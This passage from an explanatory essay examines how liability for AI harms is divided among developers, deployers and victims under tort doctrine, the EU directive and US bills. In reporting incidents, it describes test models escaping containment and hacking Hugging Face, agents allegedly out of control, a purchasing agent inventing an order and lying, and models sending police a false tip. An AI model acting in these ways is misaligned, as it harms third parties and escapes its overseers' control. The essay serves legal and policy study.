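Strict liability would not deal with disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Suppose that a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer has $500 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $500 million. The other $9.5 billion gives it no financial reason to take care. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that involve the same danger. If the developer also expected 100 smaller accidents from the same fault, courts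 could add $95 million to the damages for each accident.

This would make the developer pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and the number of smaller accidents to expect. A legislature would also have to relax the usual requirement of malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that, under the Constitution, punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. If each smaller accident cost $5 million, the extra $95 million would be 19 times the compensation.

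### Misuse and lost public benefits

Ramakrishnan's first objection to strict liability concerns misuse. Suppose a beginner learns enough programming from a model to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay, although it only released a model that teaches programming well. The developer would also pay if a university carelessly fine-tuned a sound model and the new version misdiagnosed a patient. Negligence gives judges ways to dismiss such claims early. For example, courts have held that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have driving licences.

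Strict liability can also make a developer withhold useful answers. Suppose people ask a model a million questions a year about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer is worth $3 to the user but earns the developer ten cents. A few people use the answers to harm themselves, causing $500,000 of harm in total. The answers do $3 million of good, but a strictly liable developer would earn $100,000 and owe $500,000, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, it would owe nothing if answering was reasonable.

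A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if frontier AI creates more social value than cost, building it should be profitable. That is true only if developers can charge for enough of that value, and in this example they collect a thirtieth. Weil and Shavell would instead subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop the refusals, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. To subsidise particular answers, the government would have to know which ones were useful.

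A narrower strict liability rule could apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. Running a cyberattack without human help might count, but whether finding weaknesses in complicated software should is less clear. Courts have also generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them. Some dangerous abilities may help defenders more than attackers once many models have them. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

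The *Restatement* also excludes activities in common usage. Ramakrishnan thinks this exclusion will become a bigger obstacle to strict liability as dangerous abilities spread. Few companies train frontier models, so training them is not common in the way that driving is. But a court could still find it to be in common usage by comparing it to supplying gas, which reaches most homes even though few companies do it.

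In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reject a single rule and would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the setting and the harm. This seems more sensible than applying the same rule to a dosage question and a designed pathogen, though it would still be difficult to decide where one category ends and another begins.

### Deciding not to release a model

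Weil also relies on Shavell's distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Weil thinks negligence covers precautions but not the decision to carry on a dangerous activity at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Releasing a model despite a large risk that nobody can reduce could be negligent for the same reason. A developer that argued in its defence that the risk could not be reduced would invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had tried this, and developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions.

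His argument is persuasive for models that nobody should have released, but those are extreme cases, like a drug too harmful for anyone to take. If releasing a model is reasonable, a court is unlikely to decide that the developer should have run 1,000 copies instead of 10,000, so a careful developer would pay nothing for the harm done by the other 9,000.

### Disasters that would bankrupt the developer

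Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also works better than strict liability when a disaster would cost more than the developer has. In his example, the developer has $5 billion and a disaster would cost $200 billion. The table adds the developer's expected cost under strict liability, counting both the safety measures and the chance of losing the full $5 billion.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost |
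|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic ones. Under negligence, if courts treated the comprehensive measures as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million on them and owe nothing after a disaster. That is less than the $60 million it would expect to bear with the basic measures, so negligence would lead to more safety than strict liability.

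Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures, but his own figures imply otherwise, at least for a developer that cares only about money. Escaping liability altogether is worth at most $100 million, half the cost of those measures. If courts required the comprehensive measures, the developer would do better to choose the basic ones and risk bankruptcy.

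### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. The company later disclosed breaches of several other services.

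On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show that it had them under control (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California then subpoenaed OpenAI too (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), and Delaware opened an investigation (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Several US senators also called for civil and criminal liability (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

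In late September, a public-interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court. The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of AI agents were out of control and failed to stop them (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It wants the court to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

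OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so there was no customer to share the blame. It was testing the models internally and had not sold them, so product liability probably does not apply. Laws against hacking are also a poor fit, because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access without authorization and California's main computer-crime law requires the defendant to act knowingly. California's Assembly Bill 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that the models acted on their own, but it does not establish intent. The allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control therefore matters, although knowing that is not quite the same as knowingly entering Hugging Face's servers.

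Negligence fits better. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI failed to contain and monitor the models properly. If OpenAI replied that nobody could have foreseen this particular attack, Hugging Face could cite *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, which argues that developers should not escape liability just because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. But Hugging Face may have lost only money, such as the cost of investigating the breach, and OpenAI might owe it no duty to prevent purely financial loss.

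Ramakrishnan's first reform could establish the duty of care, because a person who deliberately broke into the servers would commit a crime. His wording covers agents that a developer *releases*, so a court would have to extend it to models that escape from a test. He would probably welcome that, since he sees it as one of negligence's main advantages that it covers internal use. The malfunction rule would then let a jury infer carelessness from the attack itself. That inference may not be needed here, because taking nearly a week to notice is already evidence of poor monitoring.

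Porcaro would apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which he calls ultrahazardous. Several of Ramakrishnan's objections do not apply to this case, because no outsider misused the models, OpenAI was using them rather than selling them, and few companies test unreleased frontier models. The main obstacle, as Porcaro concedes, is that the doctrine usually requires a risk of physical harm. Strict liability would also make testing more expensive, and testing benefits the public by revealing dangerous abilities, but it would give developers a strong reason to test securely.

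Even with both reforms, on Weil's view of negligence, Hugging Face would bear its own losses if OpenAI persuaded a jury that it had taken reasonable care. Any compensation might also be small compared with the danger the incident revealed, since Porcaro describes the reported loss of data as fairly benign. Weil designed his punitive damages for cases like this, in which a small accident points to a much larger risk.

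### Looking for and disclosing risks

Under negligence as well as product liability, developers can be discouraged from testing and disclosing results by the fear that victims will use those results in court. Ramakrishnan notes that bad publicity already gives companies a reason to keep quiet. He finds the added pressure from lawsuits especially worrying for frontier AI because the public depends on developers to discover many of its risks.

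Switching to strict liability would not solve the problem. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Victims would also still have to prove which model caused the harm. A hosted model can leave logs that connect it to a cyberattack, while a criminal who runs downloaded weights may leave no such record. This can give developers a reason to publish weights even when doing so is more dangerous. Under negligence, a developer that published weights without good reason would at least risk being found careless, but strict liability would remove that deterrent.

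Litigation also reveals information. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and Ramakrishnan cites studies suggesting that harm to a company's reputation deters it more than the damages it pays. But this information emerges only after someone has been hurt and sued. *Catastrophic Liability* is more optimistic about voluntary disclosure, arguing that developers can improve safety and cut costs by documenting how they manage risks. That may be true for a developer with good safety practices, but one that expects to find serious faults has more to lose from disclosure.

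### Regulation before harm occurs

This is one reason Ramakrishnan wants outside checks on developers before anyone is harmed. If a regulator requires a test, the developer can't protect itself by staying ignorant. A regulator can also require precautions that the threat of damages would never make worthwhile, such as the $200 million of measures for the developer with $5 billion. In the Hugging Face incident, a regulator could have checked the test environment before OpenAI ran the models.

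In a Lawfare article, Ramakrishnan likewise gives tort law an important but secondary role. He would keep both tort law and regulation, but would probably choose regulation if he had to choose one. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so regulators may miss risks or come to depend too heavily on the companies they oversee. Tort claims would still give developers a reason to deal with dangers that regulators overlooked.

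## Laws and bills that divide liability between developer and deployer

Legislatures can settle questions that courts have left open, such as whether software is a product and whether a stranger can recover lost money. The European Union has answered both for defective products in its new Product Liability Directive. The closest American counterpart is the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted two model bills for state legislatures, including Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*.

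| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 | Senate bill | Model text from July 2026, with no force until a state adopts it |
| Who is liable | Makers of products and components | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Frontier developers, plus distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm |
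| Standard | Strict liability for defects | Negligence, broken warranties and strict liability for defects | State product liability law, with added factors |
| Purely financial loss | Not covered | Covered | Left to state law |
| When a modifier becomes liable as the maker | It substantially modifies the product outside the maker's control | It makes a major change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated | It makes an unforeseeable change that causes the harm |
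| Contracts | Cannot reduce the victim's rights | Cannot unreasonably limit liability | Cannot make others indemnify a frontier developer |

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985, treats software as a product whether customers download it or use it online, so it covers both downloaded weights and hosted models. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, but it can generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that missed a defect only because it failed to run a known test could not use that defence.

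Under EU law, information on its own is still not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer about cleaning products is also just information. The injured customer would do better to argue that the software lacked a filter for dangerous advice, much as American claimants challenge an app's design instead of its words.

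If an integrator built the hardware shop's chatbot on a developer's model, the integrator is the manufacturer of the chatbot and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. When a defect in the model makes the chatbot defective, the customer can collect the full damages from either company. The developer can avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions. The directive normally doesn't cover the shop, unless it put its own name on the chatbot and so presented itself as the manufacturer. If the shop merely failed to check the chatbot's answers, the customer would have to sue it for carelessness under national law.

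A company that substantially modifies a product and then markets it also counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it increases the risk or creates a new hazard, and changes the product in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals might qualify. But a developer whose risk assessment discussed that danger would find it harder to shift liability to the company that fine-tuned the model than one whose assessment ignored it, which puts the more thorough developer at a disadvantage.

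Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, that was within its control. This gives the developer of a hosted model a reason to keep correcting it after release. Because the rule depends on the developer's ability to supply the update, it doesn't penalise a developer for supervising its customers closely, as the control test in agency law does.

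No contract can reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, but the companies are largely free to divide the cost among themselves. The directive expressly lets an integrator waive its right to recover from a small software company. A large developer with enough bargaining power could use its contracts to leave most of the cost with the integrator.

### Proof, and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

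A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the court will presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, which gives it a reason to keep good test records.

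The presumption about malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposed rule, but it establishes a defect rather than carelessness. A second EU measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims prove carelessness by developers or deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Without the directive, the EU has common rules for companies that make AI products, but claims against careless deployers depend on the laws of 27 countries.

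Even the common rules need national legislation, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. The German government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, victims there cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, because directives do not by themselves create duties between private parties. Courts would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed, and some victims might have a claim against the state instead.

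### The AI LEAD Act

Under the AI LEAD Act, a victim could sue a developer for careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Liability on the last ground would be strict, so it would apply even if the developer "exercised all possible care". For a design claim, the victim would have to identify a reasonable alternative design unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The court could also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

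The bill defines "design" broadly, to include the choice of training data, testing, auditing and a model's unexpected behaviours. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection that design claims direct the jury's attention away from how the developer tested its model. The definition does not clearly cover screening customers or having a team review use of the model for misuse after release.

A deployer is liable as if it were the developer when it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended use. Otherwise, the court must dismiss a deployer that asks to leave the case if the developer is a party and can pay any likely judgment. This arrangement works well in Case A, where the developer's fix was the only precaution worth buying. In Case B, deployers that expected a dismissal would not spend $2,000 each on human review, so without bargaining, the total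 cost would be $14 million instead of $11 million.

The deployer is liable in the developer's place if the victim can't bring the developer to court or if the developer is insolvent. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the developer, though in these cases that may be worthless. If the developer is "available and solvent", the deployer can seek dismissal, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This gives deployers a reason to choose developers that can pay.

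The drafting leaves a gap between those two outcomes. Suppose a developer is a party to the case, has $12 million and owes $20 million. The deployer cannot insist on a dismissal, because the developer can't pay in full. But the deployer takes the developer's place only when the developer is not a party, so the bill leaves unclear who owes the missing $8 million. Another clause makes a developer and deployer that are both at fault "jointly and severally liable" for the portion each caused. Joint and several liability ordinarily means that either owes the whole sum, so a court would have to decide whether each owes the whole sum or only its own portion.

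Developers could also influence the split through their documentation, because any uses they specify for a system determine its intended use. A cautious developer might therefore exclude negotiation, medical advice and all other risky uses, then accuse deployers of misuse. The strict claim limits this tactic because it covers misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. Both companies might then be liable, which is better for safety than excusing the developer but would make it harder for deployers to predict what they owe.

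The bill makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. It does not mention clauses that require the deployer to indemnify the developer. Such a clause leaves the developer fully liable to the victim and shifts the cost to the deployer afterwards, so a court could decide that the ban does not cover it.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Frontier AI Product Liability Act would close that loophole by voiding any clause that requires another company in the supply chain to indemnify a frontier developer, even if the parties agree to it after the harm. A developer could still promise to indemnify its customers. The Future of Life Institute's summary (2026) presents the ban as protection for smaller businesses against predatory contracts, and the bill's findings add that these businesses have little ability to test the model or avoid its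 faults. That is true of faults in the weights, but an integrator can prevent some harms more cheaply than the developer can, and the bill would also void agreements that the integrator indemnify the developer for those harms.

The bill declares every frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer. A developer counts as a frontier developer if it has used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run, or if it develops or controls a general-purpose model that could cause serious harm if nobody meaningfully controlled it. The bill excludes systems built and used exclusively for one narrow task, however dangerous.

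Ordinary fine-tuning and prompt writing do not make a customer the manufacturer. The developer must prove both that someone changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen and that the change caused the harm. An integrator or deployer that contributed to the harm can be liable alongside the developer, and the victim may collect full damages from any of them. Courts would then divide the damages among the companies according to their part in the defect, what they knew about the model's risks and how close their conduct was to the harm.

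Under the bill, jurors deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped it, who had access to it, how the developer monitored it and how independent the testers were. These factors cover much of what Ramakrishnan thinks product liability misses. The developer would also have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against it if it failed to produce them. Avoiding tests could therefore hurt a developer in court, which reduces the advantage of not knowing about a model's risks. The bill goes further than the AI LEAD Act here, though jurors may find it hard to treat a badly staffed review team as a defect in the model.

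The institute's second bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2026), deployers, startups and university researchers would not be liable. Excluding deployers makes sense if only the developer can prevent a catastrophe. But a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer, so the developer would still have too little reason to invest in safety unless the state also required insurance or allowed punitive damages for smaller accidents.

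### Models with published weights

Axios raises a case that tests all these laws and bills, in which a business builds an AI agent on an open model in the cloud and the agent harms another company. Suppose also that the business has fine-tuned away the model's safeguards, and that the harm includes a physical injury to one of the other company's workers.

The EU directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a developer released a model on those terms, a business that built an agent with it could be liable as the agent's manufacturer, but the developer would not be. A company that published model weights to promote its other products might not qualify for the exclusion.

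The American texts have no comparable exclusion. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer avoids strict liability only for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, and anyone who publishes weights can anticipate that users will remove safeguards. Under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, which is more explicit, a change does not count as a substantial alteration if the developer should have known that releasing the model would enable it. The cloud company could be a distributor, since the definition includes hosting, but it would owe damages only if its own conduct helped cause the injury.

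This gives a developer a strong reason to test, before publishing the weights, how easily others can remove its safeguards. It might also discourage publication, because the developer would pay for some misuse that it could not stop. The EU's exclusion avoids that effect but also protects developers whose noncommercial releases are careless.

### The lamp fraud under two American texts

In the lamp case, an AI purchasing agent invented an order for 20,000 lamps, and the supplier lost $180,000. The EU directive would not compensate the supplier, because it covers only natural persons and excludes purely financial loss.

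The AI LEAD Act counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, so the supplier would avoid the problem that defeats its ordinary negligence claim. It could sue both the model's developer and the integrator, which counts as a developer under the bill because it designed the purchasing agent. The supplier could propose, as an alternative design, a model trained not to deceive in negotiations or a check that blocked any message about an order missing from the ordering system.

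The retailer would probably leave the case, because it used the purchasing agent to negotiate with suppliers, as the integrator intended, and did not change it. If the developer and integrator were both in court and able to pay, they would share the loss. The bill would therefore give the retailer little reason to read the agent's emails or relax its target for cutting costs. The retailer could still face a state claim that treats the email as the retailer's own statement, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

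The supplier may be unable to sue under the bill if it is a company. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue includes individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, not companies. A lamp maker trading under his own name could sue, but an incorporated one might have to persuade a court that Congress meant to include it, or persuade an attorney general to act.

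Under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, the retailer could remain a defendant because the retailer's demanding target and lack of supervision might count as a cause of the harm. The developer could not use an indemnity to pass its own liability to the retailer. But the supplier would probably recover nothing, because the bill does not define harm and relies on each state's product liability law, which seldom compensates purely financial loss. If the agent had instead lied about the flammability of lamp oil and a warehouse worker had been burned, the worker could sue all three companies and collect the full damages from any company whose conduct had helped cause the burns.

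### Two bills about AI agents

On 30 September 2026, Hawley held a Senate hearing on AI agents that cause harm nobody intended, where speakers discussed the Hugging Face incident. The next day, he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate standards for developers and operators, the companies that run the agents. An operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy warned that executives might go to prison.

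These standards put most of the pressure on the developer, which is sensible where the danger lies in the model's hacking skill, since a deployer can do little to change that. But a deployer that never read its agent's logs would face less legal risk than one that read them and discovered break-ins, unless courts treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The standard for developers avoids that problem because it covers what they should have known. The bill would be better if it separated prison sentences from damages, because imprisoning someone for carelessness is much harder to justify than making a company pay for it.

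Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act a week after the Senate hearing. She described it as a discussion draft in her release, which Targeted News Service carried. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Developers would owe damages even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

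The difference matters most when good safeguards fail. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's network and causes $2 million of damage, although its developer had installed every reasonable safeguard. The developer would owe nothing under the Hawley-Murphy bill but could owe the full $2 million under the CLAIM Act. Liability under the CLAIM Act would give the developer a reason to look for safeguards that no court has yet required. But it would also be open to Ramakrishnan's objections to broad strict liability, especially if a deployer's instructions led to the break-in.

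A third bill, Senator Warner's S. 5051, concerns agents that act for consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability among the bill's open questions. For example, a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" might get a far more expensive room than expected, and it is unclear whether the agent misunderstood the request or the user worded it badly.

### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, agrees that current law would work better than new rules. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push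 Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force threatened unspecified consequences for companies that delayed.

Bessent's principle is sound, but current law does not reliably put it into effect. The lamp supplier, for example, has no clear claim against the developer, and the federal hacking law requires intent. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against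 contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

Defence lawyers have the opposite complaint. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and medical device litigation, objects that the AI LEAD Act's findings treat chatbots as the cause of teenagers' deaths although no court had yet found a company liable. The post also notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, but this should matter little for models because their copies are identical. The complaint about the findings is fair, but Congress does not have to wait for a verdict before deciding who should pay for future harm. The complaint is stronger against the bill's effective date. The Senate Judiciary Committee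 explains that the Act would also apply to new lawsuits over harm that occurred before it became law, and liability for that harm cannot change how much care companies took. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports the bill because it places responsibility on the companies that make AI products.

Some proposals would protect developers instead. The RISE Act, whose text appears on congress.wiki, would give them immunity for errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client. A developer would have to publish documentation of how the product works and would remain liable for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. Professionals can check an AI system's answers, and the documentation would help them do so. But in a situation like Case A, they would pay for checking while the developer failed to make a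 cheaper fix. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework that would also protect developers from liability for third parties' misuse.

Other drafts would impose a general duty of care. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from early 2026, would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). A September draft from Senate negotiators would also impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Such a duty could help strangers who lose only money, if it covered financial harm. But the September draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect on victims would depend on which state claims survived. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, expressly lets states keep or adopt stronger protections.

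Congress has not passed any of these bills. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

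## Dividing the damages through fault shares, contracts and insurance

A judgment against several companies fixes what each owes the victim, but a company may end up paying more or less than that. The amount depends on how the jury divides the fault, which companies can pay, what they have promised one another and whether an insurer covers the loss.

### Several liability and joint and several liability

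Suppose a warehouse worker suffers burns because an AI purchasing agent lied about the flammability of lamp oil. The loss is $1 million, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the integrator and 30% to the retailer.

Most American states use *comparative fault*, which reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault. A worker who was 10% at fault for ignoring a label could recover $900,000 of $1 million in damages. In many states, a victim whose share reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state, recovers nothing. A few states still apply *contributory negligence*, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing.

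States also differ on how much of the award each defendant owes. Under *several liability*, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the worker can collect the whole $1 million from any one of them, and a company that pays more than its share can claim *contribution* from the others. The two rules lead to the same result unless one of the companies can't pay. The table shows what happens when the integrator is insolvent and the worker was not at fault.

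| Who bears the loss | All can pay, either rule | Integrator insolvent, several liability | Integrator insolvent, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $625,000 |
| Integrator | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Retailer | $300,000 | $300,000 | $375,000 |
| Worker | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |

In the last column, the developer and the retailer divide the integrator's $200,000 in proportion to their own fault, five to three. American courts and statutes usually divide a missing share this way, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026). In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, for example, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault bore 20% and 80% of the damages. A victim who was partly at fault may also have to bear some of the missing share. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, a driver who was 20% at fault bore twice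 as much of an insolvent defendant's share as a defendant who was 10% at fault.

Joint and several liability therefore gives the retailer a reason to choose an integrator that can pay its share of the damages. Under several liability, the integrator's insolvency costs the retailer nothing, and the worker, who had no say in choosing the integrator, loses $200,000.

Many states mix the two rules. In Pennsylvania, a defendant generally becomes liable for the whole award once its share of the fault reaches 60%. In California, defendants are jointly liable for medical bills and lost wages but only severally liable for pain and suffering. California courts make an exception for strict product liability and hold companies in the same product's chain of distribution jointly liable for both kinds of damages. If one defendant is insolvent, a victim may therefore recover more by proving that a model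 was defective than that its developer was careless.

A 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between AI developers and deployers according to their relative fault in state discrimination claims over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. Courts will still need evidence of what each company knew and could have changed.

### Why an employer takes on the whole share

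Under the American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment, a vicariously liable party owes the entire share of the person whose tort it answers for, even in a state that uses several liability. If a courier firm's driver is 70% at fault for a crash and another motorist is 30% at fault, the firm owes 70% of the damages. If the firm itself was careful, it has no separate fault for the jury to compare with the driver's.

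A firm that was itself careless owes its own share of the damages as well as its employee's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, which made the employer liable for the whole award.

An employer that pays damages for an employee's tort can in theory recover them from the employee. If courts treated the purchasing agent as the retailer's employee, the retailer could not recover anything from the software and would need a claim against the integrator or developer, based on that company's own fault or on a contract.

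Under current law, a jury can't assign a share of fault to the software, so jurors who think the AI was to blame have to assign its share elsewhere.

### How mock jurors reassign an AI system's fault

To find out where it goes, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, an online research service. Each read descriptions of two out of four invented accidents. In one, scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the other three, an AI-written weight-loss plan harmed a man with kidney problems, an author's unpublished manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system, and an AI system deleted business data from a shared server.

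Participants in the experiment divided the fault in three phases. They first split 100% of it among the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind the AI and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and split the fault among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each party would owe. The paper calls the company behind the AI the deployer, but its role in the accidents is closer to a developer's, and the person using the AI is closer to a deployer.

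Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks on both accidents, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so more often for the manuscript and the deleted data, where the researchers had written the company as a cause of the harm. Participants who thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel were only slightly more inclined to blame the AI, if at all.

Three participants who judged the leaked manuscript show what could happen in the second phase. All three had first put 10% of the fault on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI.

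| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first division assigned the AI's whole share of fault to the company, just as an employer would have to take on an employee's share. The second raised everyone's share by about the same proportion. The third cut the company's share and put more fault on the victim and the user. If the loss were $100,000 and each defendant owed only its own share, the company would pay $55,000 under the first division and $30,000 under the third. The victim would recover $90,000 under the first and $75,000 under the third.

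The researchers call this movement "blame leakage". Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the responses that passed the checks. In 71 of these (73%), some of that blame went to the victim, the user or both instead of the company. But this count includes people like the second participant, who merely kept the other shares in proportion. When the researchers adjusted for that, leakage remained in 26 of 95 responses (27%).

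The lower figure is the better guide. The higher one counts as leakage any case where a participant gave the company less than the AI's whole share, which makes sense only if the law should treat the company like an employer. In two of the accidents, the researchers described the company as having no causal role, so a participant who moved the AI's share to the user may have read the facts correctly. The participants also worked alone from short descriptions, with no lawyers to argue that the company had trained the AI. Even so, if a quarter of the jurors who blame an AI react like the third participant, companies will sometimes pay less for a fault in a model because jurors blame the model itself.

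### Liability cliffs

The experiment's third phase tested whether jurors who knew about a "liability cliff" would adjust the percentage of fault to get the result they wanted. The researchers use this term for a point at which one more percentage point of fault greatly changes what someone pays. Under one rule in the experiment, a company that was 50% at fault owed half of the recoverable damages, but at 51% it could owe all of them.

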